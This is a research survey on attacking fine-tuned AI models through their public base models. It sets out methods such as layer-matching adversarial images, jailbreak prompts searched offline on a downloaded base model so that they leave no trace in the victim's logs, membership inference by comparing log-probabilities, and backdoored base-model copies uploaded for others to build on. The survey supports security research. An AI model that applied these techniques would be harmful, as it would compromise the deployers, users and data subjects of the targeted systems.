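# Attacking deployed AI models through the pretrained models and training pipelines behind them

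## Pretrained models, the models built on them, and what an attacker can know

A pretrained model, or base model, is a model trained on a broad body of data and released for others to adapt. Companies that need a model for one job, such as reading road signs or answering customers' questions, rarely train one from scratch. Instead, they download a base model and continue its training on a smaller collection of their own data. This second round of training is called fine-tuning, and it produces a derived model. The owner may keep the derived model private, but an attacker can still study the base model, which remains open to anyone, often along with a description of its training method and part of its training data.

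*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) likened the situation to a flaw in a popular software library that affects every program using it. Developers accept the risk, knowingly or not, because training from scratch takes so much data and computing time. The paper's example is InceptionV3, a 48-layer Google image model that took about 1.28 million labelled images and two weeks on eight graphics processors to train. Language models need far more data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 520 billion parameters.

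The term "base model" causes confusion because some writers use it only for a language model that has been trained on internet text but not yet trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Many of the open-weight models that companies build on (models whose weights, the numbers set in training, anyone can download) have already had this further training. In *One Leak Away*, a study of fine-tuned language models, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) count such models as pretrained, and that broader meaning is the useful one here.

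### How developers adapt a base model

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes on a new list, which is the model's representation of the input at that layer. In an image classifier, most of the layers form a reusable backbone that turns the picture into features useful for many tasks, and the last layer turns those features into a label.

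Wang and colleagues sort adaptation methods by how many layers the developer leaves unchanged. The developer copies the first N − 1 layers of an N-layer base model and adds a new final layer, sized for the categories of the new task. The developer then freezes the weights of the first K layers and trains the rest.

If K is N − 1, only the new final layer is trained. This takes the least computation and suits a task close to the original, such as recognising a new set of faces with a model that already recognises faces. If K is smaller, some of the copied layers are trained as well, which helps when the tasks are less alike and the developer has more data. If K is zero, every layer is trained and the base weights are only a starting point. This takes the most data and suits a task quite different from the original.

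Even a modest amount of full fine-tuning is expensive for language models, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, LoRA keeps W fixed and adds the product of two matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns, where r is small. The layer then computes with W + BA, and training changes only B and A. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. The developer can distribute B and A as a small separate file, called an adapter, or permanently add their product to W.

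When a developer freezes the first K layers, the derived model's representation at layer K is identical to the base model's for any input. LoRA also freezes the original weights, but the added update BA changes the output of each layer that has one, so the two models' representations differ by an amount that depends on the training.

### How many models have a parent

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) counts a model as derived if it inherits another model's weights and is then trained further, compressed or merged. A model that shares only another model's architecture or code does not count.

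Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the best recent count on roughly those lines in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. They collected the records of all 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face, a large public repository for AI models, as of February 3, 2026, and found a usable link between parent and child for 750,495 of them, about 29%. Removing faulty links left 685,139 models, of which 61,386 were bases and about 624,000 were derived. The derived models included 270,177 adapters (the family to which LoRA belongs), 243,502 ordinary fine-tunes, 124,908 quantised models (copies with less precise weights, which run on cheaper hardware) and 14,455 merges of several models. These groups add up to more than the total number of derived models, so some models evidently count in more than one group.

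These figures are lower bounds. Uploaders can leave the base model field blank, and nobody checks what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the site document no parent. A public repository also omits the derived models that companies keep on their own servers, which are the ones an attacker would most often want to reach.

Counts for single families are even less reliable. Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 151,448 derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to a 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that the number was above 300,000. The two counts may define derivatives differently. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen.

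Downloads are very concentrated, with the 200 most downloaded models accounting for 49.6% of the site's total in the same March analysis. An attack on one popular base model may therefore affect many products, and an attacker who has to guess which base model a product uses can start with a short list.

### Adversarial examples and surrogate models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong or behaves as the attacker wants. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for an image x′ within some small distance of x that makes the model output a label other than y. In a targeted attack, the wrong label must be one the attacker chose beforehand.

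Random changes rarely achieve this. The usual method uses the model's weights to calculate, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would push the model towards the error. The attacker nudges every pixel in the harmful direction, trims the result so that it stays close to the original, and repeats. Text is harder to work with because tokens can't be changed by small amounts, so the search has to swap whole tokens. The aim is often a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse.

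The calculation needs the model's weights, which the owner of a private model does not release. An attacker can instead query the target repeatedly and infer the harmful direction from its outputs. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, say such methods need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries. Vassilev and colleagues say recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. In either case, the target's owner could notice the queries.

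The other way is to do the calculation on a different model that the attacker controls, called a surrogate model (Vassilev and colleagues say "substitute", Arakelyan and colleagues "proxy"), and then try the result on the target. If the attack works on the target too, it has transferred. A surrogate can be unrelated to the target, but the target's public base model is a much closer match because the target started from the same weights. The attacker can use the base model as it is or fine-tune a copy the way the target's owner probably did.

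Studies report two success rates for these attacks. The attack success rate is the share that work on the surrogate, and the transfer success rate is the share that work on the target. Arakelyan and colleagues count every altered image that the target mislabels as a transfer success, including those it would have mislabelled without the alteration. Tan and colleagues count only the prompts that succeed on both models, so the two studies' transfer rates are not directly comparable.

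### What an attacker can know

Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight chat model, fine-tunes it with LoRA on 50,000 old conversations between customers and staff, and puts the chatbot on its website. The bank doesn't say which model it started from. What might an outsider know about the pipeline, meaning everything that went into producing the chatbot?

The base weights are the file that the bank downloaded. The architecture, meaning the number and type of layers and how they connect, comes with that file, although an attacker might know a model's architecture without having its weights. The fine-tuning data are the conversations, and an attacker can have partial knowledge of them. The attacker will not have the bank's records but can probably write or find customer-service chats that resemble them. The training method is LoRA, including the choice of layers the bank applied it to. The settings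 are smaller decisions, such as the value of r, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The chatbot's own final weights differ from the other items because anyone who has them does not need a surrogate.

Arakelyan and colleagues express a list like this in notation. They write a model as M(D, W, B, F(T, Z)), where D is the fine-tuning data, W the final weights, B the backbone with its weights, T the mode of tuning and Z its depth, and they replace whatever the attacker lacks with an asterisk. The attacker is black-box if everything is an asterisk, white-box if nothing is, and grey-box otherwise. In their own grey-box experiments, the attacker always has the backbone.

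The NIST taxonomy defines the same three levels more loosely. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and settings. Few real attackers know this much, and Vassilev and colleagues justify the category mainly as a way to test against the worst case. Black-box attackers know almost nothing about how the model was built, though they may be able to query it. Grey-box attackers fall in between. They may know the architecture but not the weights, for instance, or have data of the same kind as the training data.

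Tan and colleagues add a stricter condition, no-box, in which the attacker gets no feedback from the target while preparing the attack. No-box describes access to the target, while the NIST levels mostly describe knowledge of it, so no-box is not simply one step below black-box on the same scale. Tan and colleagues' attacker has no access to the derived model but complete access to its base. In the table, the grey-box column follows Arakelyan and colleagues, and the last column describes Tan and colleagues' attacker.

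| | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box | No-box, base known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Architecture | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Fine-tuning data | yes | perhaps | no | no |
| Training method | yes | perhaps | no | no |
| Settings | yes | perhaps | no | no |
| Final weights of the derived model | yes | usually not | no | no |
| Queries to the derived model | yes | perhaps | yes | no |

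Wang and colleagues' attacker doesn't fit neatly into any of the columns. This attacker has the base weights and knows which layers the developer froze, but lacks the data and may send the target very few queries, perhaps only one. Wang and colleagues defend the assumption about frozen layers by pointing out that services such as Google Cloud ML published that information in their official tutorials, which many developers presumably follow.

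Owners of public models disclose more, but inconsistently. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each and found that 39% had an entry for datasets and 25% had one for training settings. A bank would publish less about its models. How much each item helps an attacker has to be tested, and some may help very little.

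### Three uses of a public base model

The most direct way to use the pretrained model against the bank is to prepare attacks on it. The attacker downloads the chat model that the bank started from, searches on a private computer for prompts that break through its refusals, and then types the best ones into the bank's website. The search can run to millions of attempts without leaving a trace in the bank's logs, and the bank's query limits don't slow it. It can even take place before the bank launches its chatbot. But the prompts may fail on the chatbot, because fine-tuning may have changed its behaviour too much or the bank may have put filters in front of it. To allow for the fine-tuning, the attacker can fine-tune several copies of the downloaded model on made-up data and keep the prompts that work on all of them.

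The base model can also help an attacker find out what was in the 50,000 conversations. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether a particular customer's complaint was among them, a question of the type that researchers call membership inference. The chatbot may assign the text of the complaint a high probability, but that alone proves little, because stock phrases are probable under any language model. The base model supplies the missing comparison. Its maker never had the bank's records, so the quantity of interest is the difference

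log p(text | chatbot) − log p(text | base model).

A stock phrase scores high under both models, so the difference is small. A large difference suggests that fine-tuning raised the probability of this particular text, though it might only have raised the probability of complaints in general. If the bank had trained only on conversations with customers who were behind on their loans, correctly guessing that a customer's conversation was in the training data would by itself reveal that the customer was behind. Vassilev and colleagues also class more ambitious aims as privacy attacks, including extracting whole training records and inferring properties of the dataset as a whole.

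This use requires more of the attacker than jailbreaking does, because an attacker with no access to the chatbot has nothing to compare. Text from a website is weaker evidence than probabilities from a programming interface, and the chatbot's weights would be better still. If the bank had posted its LoRA adapter online, the attacker would have BA itself, which is exactly the difference between the two models.

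A third attacker acts before the bank builds its chatbot, altering the public chat model's weights so that it misbehaves whenever a chosen phrase appears. The attacker then uploads the result as a convenient version of the original, perhaps quantised or ready for fine-tuning. If the bank downloads that copy, it builds its chatbot on a model that contains this planted behaviour, called a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as model poisoning, a type of supply-chain attack. The attacker doesn't need to know the bank's data or methods, but the attack works only if the backdoor survives the bank's fine-tuning and someone later sends the phrase.

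Even with ordinary care, the bank could pick up such a copy, because many respectable developers get their base models from intermediaries who compress and repackage them. By Hugging Face's figures, independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. But the attacker can't choose the victim. The bank or a student with a laptop might download the tampered copy, and the attacker may never learn who did.

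## Theory: why an attack prepared on the pretrained model can work on its derivatives

An attacker who prepares an attack on the base model assumes that the derived model still performs some of the same computation. It certainly does when the developer has frozen the first K layers, and the simplest argument for transfer starts with that case.

### Matching a frozen layer

T_K(x) is the representation of an image x at layer K, the last frozen layer, which is the same in both models. The layers the developer trained come after layer K and receive only T_K(x) as input. If an altered picture of a cat has the same representation at layer K as a picture of a dog, the later layers must produce the same output for both, whatever they learned from the developer's private data.

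Wang and colleagues turned this observation into an optimisation problem. The attacker has a source image x_s and a target image x_t, which belongs to the class the attacker wants, and looks for an altered image x′ that solves

minimise D(T_K(x′), T_K(x_t)) subject to d(x′, x_s) < P.

Here D is the straight-line distance between the two representations, d measures how different the altered picture looks from the original, and P is the largest difference the attacker will accept. For d, Wang and colleagues chose a measure of structural change called DSSIM, which follows human perception better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison does. In practice they folded the limit into the objective as a penalty:

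D(T_K(x′), T_K(x_t)) + λ · max(d(x′, x_s) − P, 0)².

The penalty is zero while the change stays within the budget, and a large λ heavily penalizes any excess. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can try several target images and keep the one whose representation is easiest to approach.

This objective doesn't use labels. The attacker needs a picture from one of the derived model's classes but doesn't need to know how the model tells the classes apart. An ordinary adversarial example aimed at the base model's output layer is less likely to work on a derived model, because the developer discards that layer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, fewer than 0.3% of such examples fooled the derived models.

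### When the match is imperfect

A change small enough to escape notice rarely produces a perfect match. How large a gap can the attacker afford?

If the only layer after K is a linear one, a short calculation gives a safe limit. The model scores each class by multiplying the representation by that class's weight vector w, and it picks the class with the highest score. Let h_t be the representation of the target image and h′ that of the altered image, and suppose that "dog" leads "cat" by 3 on the target image. On the altered image, the lead is

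3 + (w_dog − w_cat)·(h′ − h_t).

The dot product of two vectors is at least minus the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). So if w_dog − w_cat has length 2, the lead is at least 3 − 2‖h′ − h_t‖, which is positive when the gap ‖h′ − h_t‖ is below 3/2. With more classes, each rival to "dog" has its own ratio of lead to length of weight difference, and "dog" is guaranteed to stay ahead of all of them if the gap is below the smallest ratio.

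Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved this inequality as a guarantee for defenders in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*. A disturbance that moves the representation by less than the limit cannot change the label. The attacker's version of the inequality replaces the clean image with the target image.

A gap within the limit is enough for the attack to succeed, but a larger gap can also work. For example, a gap of 5 doesn't hinder the attack if it lies at right angles to w_dog − w_cat. When Nern and colleagues tested a related bound, on how much an attack can increase a classifier's error, the bound was roughly 12 to 55 times the actual increase. So an attacker may well succeed with a gap much larger than the limit. The attacker can't calculate the limit beforehand, because it depends on the derived model's private final weights, and can only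 make the gap as small as possible.

The inequality also explains why the developer's own training may not fix the problem. If small changes to the input move the public representation a long way, a linear layer on top has to score the correct class far above the others to compensate. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves a similar result for a simplified model of data. Ordinary pretraining can produce features on which the best final layer for clean data is fragile, while training the base model on attacked inputs can produce features whose robustness carries over to the final model.

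### Two networks that compute the same function

Full fine-tuning and LoRA both change the pretrained model's representations. Some of these changes leave an attack working, while others make it fail. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds with a proof about two networks that give the same answers but store their information differently.

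The first network turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and outputs w·φ(x), where w is a list of weights. The second network rotates the representation with a matrix Q and adjusts the weights to compensate:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw.

The rotations cancel, because w̃·φ̃(x) = w·QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w·φ(x), so the networks give the same output on every input. For instance, one network might compute two numbers and output the first, while the other computes the same two numbers in the opposite order and outputs the second.

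Suppose an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ. The two networks agree on every input, including x + δ, so their outputs change by the same amount and attacks on the input transfer perfectly.

Suppose instead that the attacker adds δ directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ, which are generally different. In the two-number example, adding 1 to the first number raises the first network's output by 1 but does not change the second's.

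For a δ of fixed length, the strongest attack on the first network points along w. The fraction of its effect that carries over to the second network is

R = (w·Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation, Qw points in a random direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the H coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages 1/H, and R has a standard deviation of 1/√H. When H is large, R is close to normally distributed, and the average size of a normal variable, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected size of R is therefore about √(2/(πH)).

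That comes to roughly 1.2% for H = 4,096, the width of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter language models that Gupta and colleagues tested. R is negative half the time, and the attack then pushes the target the wrong way. By their tail bound, the chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

A derived model starts from its base's weights, so it is nothing like a random rotation of the base. If fine-tuning has barely changed its representations, Q is close to the identity matrix, Qw points in almost the same direction as w, and R is near 1. This conclusion is an inference, since the proof doesn't cover fine-tuning.

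The inference also assumes that the derived model's output still depends on its representations in the same way. Suppose the developer replaces w with new weights v for a new task. Moving a representation along w then changes the output in proportion to v·w, which could be close to zero even if the derived model computes exactly the same representations as the pretrained one. That would explain the failure of attacks aimed at the base model's own labels, and is a good reason to imitate a whole representation, as Wang and colleagues did, instead of pushing along one direction.

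### Tests on image classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real networks. They trained ten copies of an image classifier, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes), varying only the random seed. For 20 pictures of one class, they searched for a single alteration that would make a network assign all of them to another class. Alterations to the pixels worked about as often, or slightly less often, on the other networks as on the ones used for the search. Alterations inserted at an inner layer rarely worked on other networks. They occasionally did at the first layer, perhaps because the copies had not diverged much there. Larger alterations didn't transfer any better, nor did those prepared on seven networks at once.

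For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors inserted where word vectors would normally go and don't correspond to any typed text. They optimised soft prompts to overcome the refusals of eight independently developed models and tried each one on other models of the same width. Nearly all failed. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from images because the results varied widely between random starts, even on the attacked model. The paper's claim that text attacks do transfer between language models relies on earlier published results for different models.

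They next fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets, for up to 800 steps each, and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts now transferred consistently, and many worked as well on another of these models as on the one they were made to attack.

To see why, Gupta and colleagues compared the models' representations of the same texts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was above 0.9 for every pair of siblings and below 0.05 for independent models. The siblings had apparently kept enough of the geometry of their common starting point for even this delicate type of attack to carry over. But siblings have much else in common, so the experiment doesn't prove that geometry was the cause. The fine-tuning was also fairly light, at 800 steps.

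### Why image attacks failed between vision-language models

The rotation proof was a response to a puzzle about vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. In a common design, a vision encoder turns the picture into features, a projector converts the features into vectors that a language model can process, and the language model writes the answer.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) worked with more than 40 vision-language models. They optimised images to make a model comply with harmful requests in general. Every image worked on the model it was optimised on, but the images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. An image optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but not on any other model.

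Attack images transferred only partially, and only between very closely related models. In one experiment, four models started from identical parts, including the projector, and were trained on overlapping data. A judge model scored how harmful and useful their answers were. An image prepared on one model raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model it was prepared on. In another experiment, two models started out identical, but one had its projector trained alone before the rest, and no attack transferred between them.

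Further training also weakened the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues prepared an image on a model that had made one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of the same model. After three passes, the score had fallen to about 40%, not far above the model's score of roughly 30% with no attack. An attacker with many near-copies of the target could do much better, since images prepared on eight close relatives scored near the maximum on most targets.

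Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation for why these attacks failed, despite the claim that input attacks transfer and the fact that a picture is an input. They argue that a picture reaches the language model as a disturbance of internal vectors, which each projector arranges differently. They found that no two models had similar representations of images just after the projector, but that models built on the same language model did by the final layer. When they optimised a disturbance directly at the projector's output, against the language model alone, it transferred. They also prepared text jailbreaks on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100%, with some sign of better transfer to models built on the same language model.

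Two other explanations are possible. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that an image gives the search too much freedom. By their rough count, an attacker can choose among 10^2,000,000 images but only about 10^100 short text attacks, so the search may settle on an image that exploits quirks of the one or eight models it was optimized against. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) adds that different encoders give weight to different regions of the same image, and that a full vision-language model relies on different regions than its encoder does alone. All three explanations could be partly right.

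Transferable image attacks may be possible despite the failures of 2024. Schaeffer and colleagues expressly declined to rule them out, and *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports highly transferable ones against frontier multimodal models. Whether an attack transfers may depend a good deal on its goal. Gupta and colleagues point out that earlier successes with images often had narrower aims, such as producing one chosen response, than overriding a model's refusals for any request.

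### Where the change goes in, and where the attacker measures progress

An attacker chooses where to make the change and, separately, where to measure progress while preparing it. The phrase "representation attack" conflates these two choices. A visitor to the bank's website can change only the input, but can measure progress anywhere in a private copy of the base model, including at an inner layer.

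| Attack | Where the change goes in | Where the attacker measures progress | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, layer matching | pixels | layer K | certain if layers 1 to K are frozen and the match is close enough |
| Gupta and colleagues, image classifiers | pixels | output | usual |
| Gupta and colleagues, image classifiers | inner layer | output | rare |
| Gupta and colleagues, independent language models | vectors in place of words | output | rare |
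| Gupta and colleagues, fine-tuned siblings | vectors in place of words | output | usual |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, vision-language models | pixels | output | partial, and only between close relatives |

Layer matching is thus an input attack, even though it works by imitating a representation. It still works after a rotation, because rotating two points doesn't change the distance between them. If x′ and x_t are 0.5 apart at layer K of the base model, they are also 0.5 apart in any rotated copy of it, so the copy will confuse the two pictures just as easily. This follows from the algebra, though neither Wang and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues say so.

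An attacker who can change only the input has less power than one who can write directly into the representation. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) compares the two attackers on six models that process graphs (data made of points and links). The attacker limited to inputs broke three of the six, and success depended on how directly the model's last stage read the representation.

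Even ordinary input attacks don't always transfer. The rotation proof covers networks that give the same output for every possible input, but two classifiers that are both 95% accurate on normal pictures may classify attacked ones differently. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports weak transfer between ordinary classifiers and stronger transfer among classifiers trained on attacked inputs.

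According to *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), transfer can also be asymmetric, so an attack that transfers well from one vision-language model to a second may do much worse in the other direction. Two rotated networks could not show this asymmetry, because the angle between w and Qw is the same whichever network the attacker starts from. Shared ancestry still seems to matter in practice, since *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between detectors was strongly associated with shared pretraining.

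### Features in superposition

Why would two separately trained models ever have compatible geometries? Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose a mechanism. A network often has to represent more features, such as "has fur" or "is in French", than it has dimensions. Researchers call this superposition. The features can't all be at right angles to one another, so reading one of them also picks up traces of others. If feature i has direction v_i and strength a_i, the reading for feature j is

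a_j + Σ a_i (v_j·v_i),

where the sum runs over all the other features. On a normal input, most strengths are zero and the sum stays small. An attacker can switch on many features slightly, in a combination that no natural input would produce, so that the traces add up.

Stevinson and colleagues studied this in toy networks that had to pick which of several groups of numbers (the classes) had the largest total. Each network compressed its input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. In such a network, the best way to push an input from class j to class k is to change it in proportion to W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j), where W_e is the compression matrix and w_j and w_k are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. A standard gradient search found almost the same change, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer was wide enough to give every class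 its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

With seven classes in two dimensions, the class directions spread out around a circle. If the training inputs are independent of one another, almost any order around the circle works, and networks trained from different random seeds end up with different orders. If certain classes tend to be active together, training favors arrangements that keep them from interfering, which restricts the order. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks under three conditions and tested whether attacks transferred between networks in 45 pairs per condition. When correlations linked the classes in a ring, the networks were forced into nearly the same order every time, and 98% of attacks transferred. When correlations linked the classes only in pairs, 33% transferred, and with no correlations, 5% did.

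These attacks changed the input. The networks were all over 95% accurate, so doing the same task well is not enough for an attack to transfer between them. However, Stevinson and colleagues proved that networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same best input attacks, which agrees with Gupta and colleagues' result.

A derived model inherits its arrangement with the pretrained model's weights, so it doesn't have to reach a similar one by training on similar data. Input attacks should therefore carry over well until fine-tuning reorders the spokes. This too is an inference, because the three transfer rates come from separately trained toy networks, with no fine-tuning.

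Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the angles between class directions in larger image classifiers predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the source and the target. For ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when they limited the layer before the output to two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they allowed ten. They regard superposition as one sufficient cause of adversarial examples, and other causes may matter more in a model with spare dimensions.

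### How far fine-tuning moves the representations

None of these proofs includes a number for how far the derived model has drifted from its base, which is what an attacker would most like to know. Drift is easy to add to the layer-matching argument. Suppose fine-tuning moves the representation of any image by at most e. The gap between the altered image and the target image in the derived model is then at most the gap in the base model plus 2e. With a limit of 1.5 and a base gap of 0.5, the attack is certain to work if e is 0.4, because the derived model's gap is at most 1.3. If e is 0.6, the gap could reach 1.7, so the attack might still succeed but is no longer guaranteed to. Drift that moves both representations by the same amount in the same direction does not change the gap.

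Measurements on language models suggest that drift is often small and occurs mostly in the later layers. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained all the weights of Gemma 3 1B, a small 26-layer Google model, separately on four tasks. Cosine similarity with the original model never fell below 0.96. After 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, it was 0.996 at layer 7 and 0.960 at layer 22.

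Even at a cosine of 0.96, two vectors of equal length differ by about 28% of that length. Chopra also broke the representations down into a large set of sparse features, most of them inactive for any given text, and compared those. At layer 22, the similarity of the features was only about 0.56. An attack that depends on a few particular features could fail on a model whose representations look almost unchanged overall.

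Other studies also find that fine-tuning changes the later layers most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model before and after fine-tuning and reports a similarity above 0.98 up to layer 56, then a sharp shift in the final five layers. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same pattern across four models and several tasks. However, the amount of change varies with the task. In *SliceFine* (2025), models fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases stayed close to their base, while models fine-tuned to judge sentiment or grammar drifted further in the upper layers as the allowed rank of the update increased.

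These three studies used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among many inputs. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out that CKA, unlike cosine similarity, ignores rotations. Gupta and colleagues found pairs of independent models with a CKA as high as 0.99 and a cosine below 0.05, and soft prompts didn't transfer between independent models. A high CKA is therefore no evidence that a change inserted into the representation will carry over. Layer matching still works under rotation, so CKA is closer to the right measure for it, but researchers calculate CKA on ordinary inputs rather than the unusual ones an attacker would use.

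The attacker also faces a trade-off in choosing which layer's representation to imitate. Early layers change least in fine-tuning, so a match there is more likely to hold in the derived model. But Wang and colleagues found early representations harder to imitate within a fixed budget, because they encode basic elements such as lines and edges. Late representations are easier to imitate but more likely to have changed in fine-tuning.

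Drift is not necessarily small for every kind of adaptation. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares two versions of a robot-control model that output movements in different forms. Their first 15 layers were almost identical, with cosines above 0.999, but the final third of the network differed substantially. Some adaptations change the model even more. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks prepared on the base model nearly stopped working on a robot model whose training had rewritten the shared representation.

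## Experiments on image classifiers: what each piece of pipeline knowledge is worth

Image classifiers take little compute to train, so researchers can derive hundreds of models from the same base model and check which attacks transfer from it to them. They can also vary how much a simulated attacker knows about the training pipeline and measure how the attacks' success changes.

### Four classifiers with different numbers of frozen layers

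Wang and colleagues ran the first extensive study of this kind. They built classifiers for faces, irises, traffic signs and flowers, trying several ways of adapting a base model to each task and keeping whichever gave the highest accuracy. They adapted the face classifier from VGG-Face, a 16-layer network trained on 2.6 million pictures of 2,622 people, to recognise 65 other people. The iris and traffic-sign classifiers were based on VGG16, a 16-layer general image model, and the flower classifier on the 50-layer ResNet50.

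The attacker knew the base model and the number of frozen layers, and used the layer-matching method on 1,000 random pairs of source and target images. For attacks that only had to produce any wrong label, the attacker could choose among five target images for each source.

| Classifier | Frozen layers | Attacker's chosen label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (65 people) | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
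| Irises (1,000 people) | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (43 types) | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers (102 types) | none of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The attack succeeds less often when fewer layers are frozen, but the rows also differ in task, base model and how much visible change was allowed. Wang and colleagues set that limit by eye, and it was higher for irises and traffic signs than for faces and flowers. The 100% for irises means little, because almost any disturbance made that classifier fail. The untargeted attack on it worked about equally well whichever layer the attacker imitated.

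Attacking different layers of the same classifier is a cleaner test. Against the face classifier, imitating layer 13 or a later one gave targeted success rates above 88%, while imitating layer 10 gave only 1.2%. Against the traffic-sign classifier, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen layer, and fell at earlier and later layers, as expected from the trade-off between the two. An attacker who doesn't know how many layers the developer froze could therefore find out by sending a few test images for each layer and seeing where success peaks.

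Wang and colleagues also followed the tutorials of three machine-learning services to test the models an ordinary customer would build. Models built from Google's and Microsoft's materials, with only the last layer trained, gave the attacker's chosen label 96.5% and 99.4% of the time. On a model from a PyTorch tutorial on telling ants from bees, the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time with the copied layers frozen and, surprisingly, still 87.4% with every layer retrained. Wang and colleagues attribute this to light training, with only 25 passes through the data at a very low learning rate. The task was also easier for the attacker because, with only two classes, any wrong label is the one the attacker wants.

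Some developers can't retrain more layers without losing too much accuracy. The face classifier was 98.55% accurate with one trained layer but only 75.85% accurate with all layers trained. When Wang and colleagues cut the training data from 90 pictures per person to 50, unfreezing two more layers reduced accuracy to 19.1%, while the version with one trained layer still reached 97.69%.

### Attacks that need only the base model

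Layer matching requires a picture from the class the attacker wants to imitate. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition login may not have one, because they may not know who the authorised users are. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) presents an attack that works without such a picture.

They too used VGG-Face, which represents a face as 4,096 numbers just before its final layer. The developer's new final layer gives each authorised person a score, which is a weighted sum of those numbers. Suppose an attacker designs an image that makes the i-th number equal to a and all the others zero. Person c then gets the score

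w_c,i · a,

ignoring a small constant. Whoever has the largest weight for the i-th number wins, and the lead over everyone else grows in proportion to a. The classifier converts scores to probabilities with an exponential function (the softmax), so a large enough a makes it almost certain that it has recognised someone. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights. A set of images prepared once, each exciting a different number, will work on any classifier built on VGG-Face in this way.

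In classifiers that recognize five people, 87.8% of these images passed as one of the five with at least 99% confidence, compared with 12.6% of photographs of strangers. With 20 people, the rate was 79.2%. Passing as all five people at least once took 48 attempts on average, and passing as all 20 took 413. A standard black-box attack reached 76% against the five-person classifiers but used more than a million queries. Adding two extra trained layers on top of the base model barely helped the developer, since 85.7% of the images still passed.

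However, the images are easy to detect. The attack set one number inside the network to about 1,000, whereas the largest value Rezaei and Liu saw for a real face was 47. When they capped this number at 200, the attack's success rate fell below 0.3%. The attack therefore works best against developers who don't check for unusually large values.

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for a single pattern that an attacker could add to any picture to fool any model derived from a given base. They measured how much each layer's weights changed in fine-tuning and found that the earliest layers changed least. They therefore designed the pattern to increase activity in those layers while changing each pixel by at most 5% of the full brightness range.

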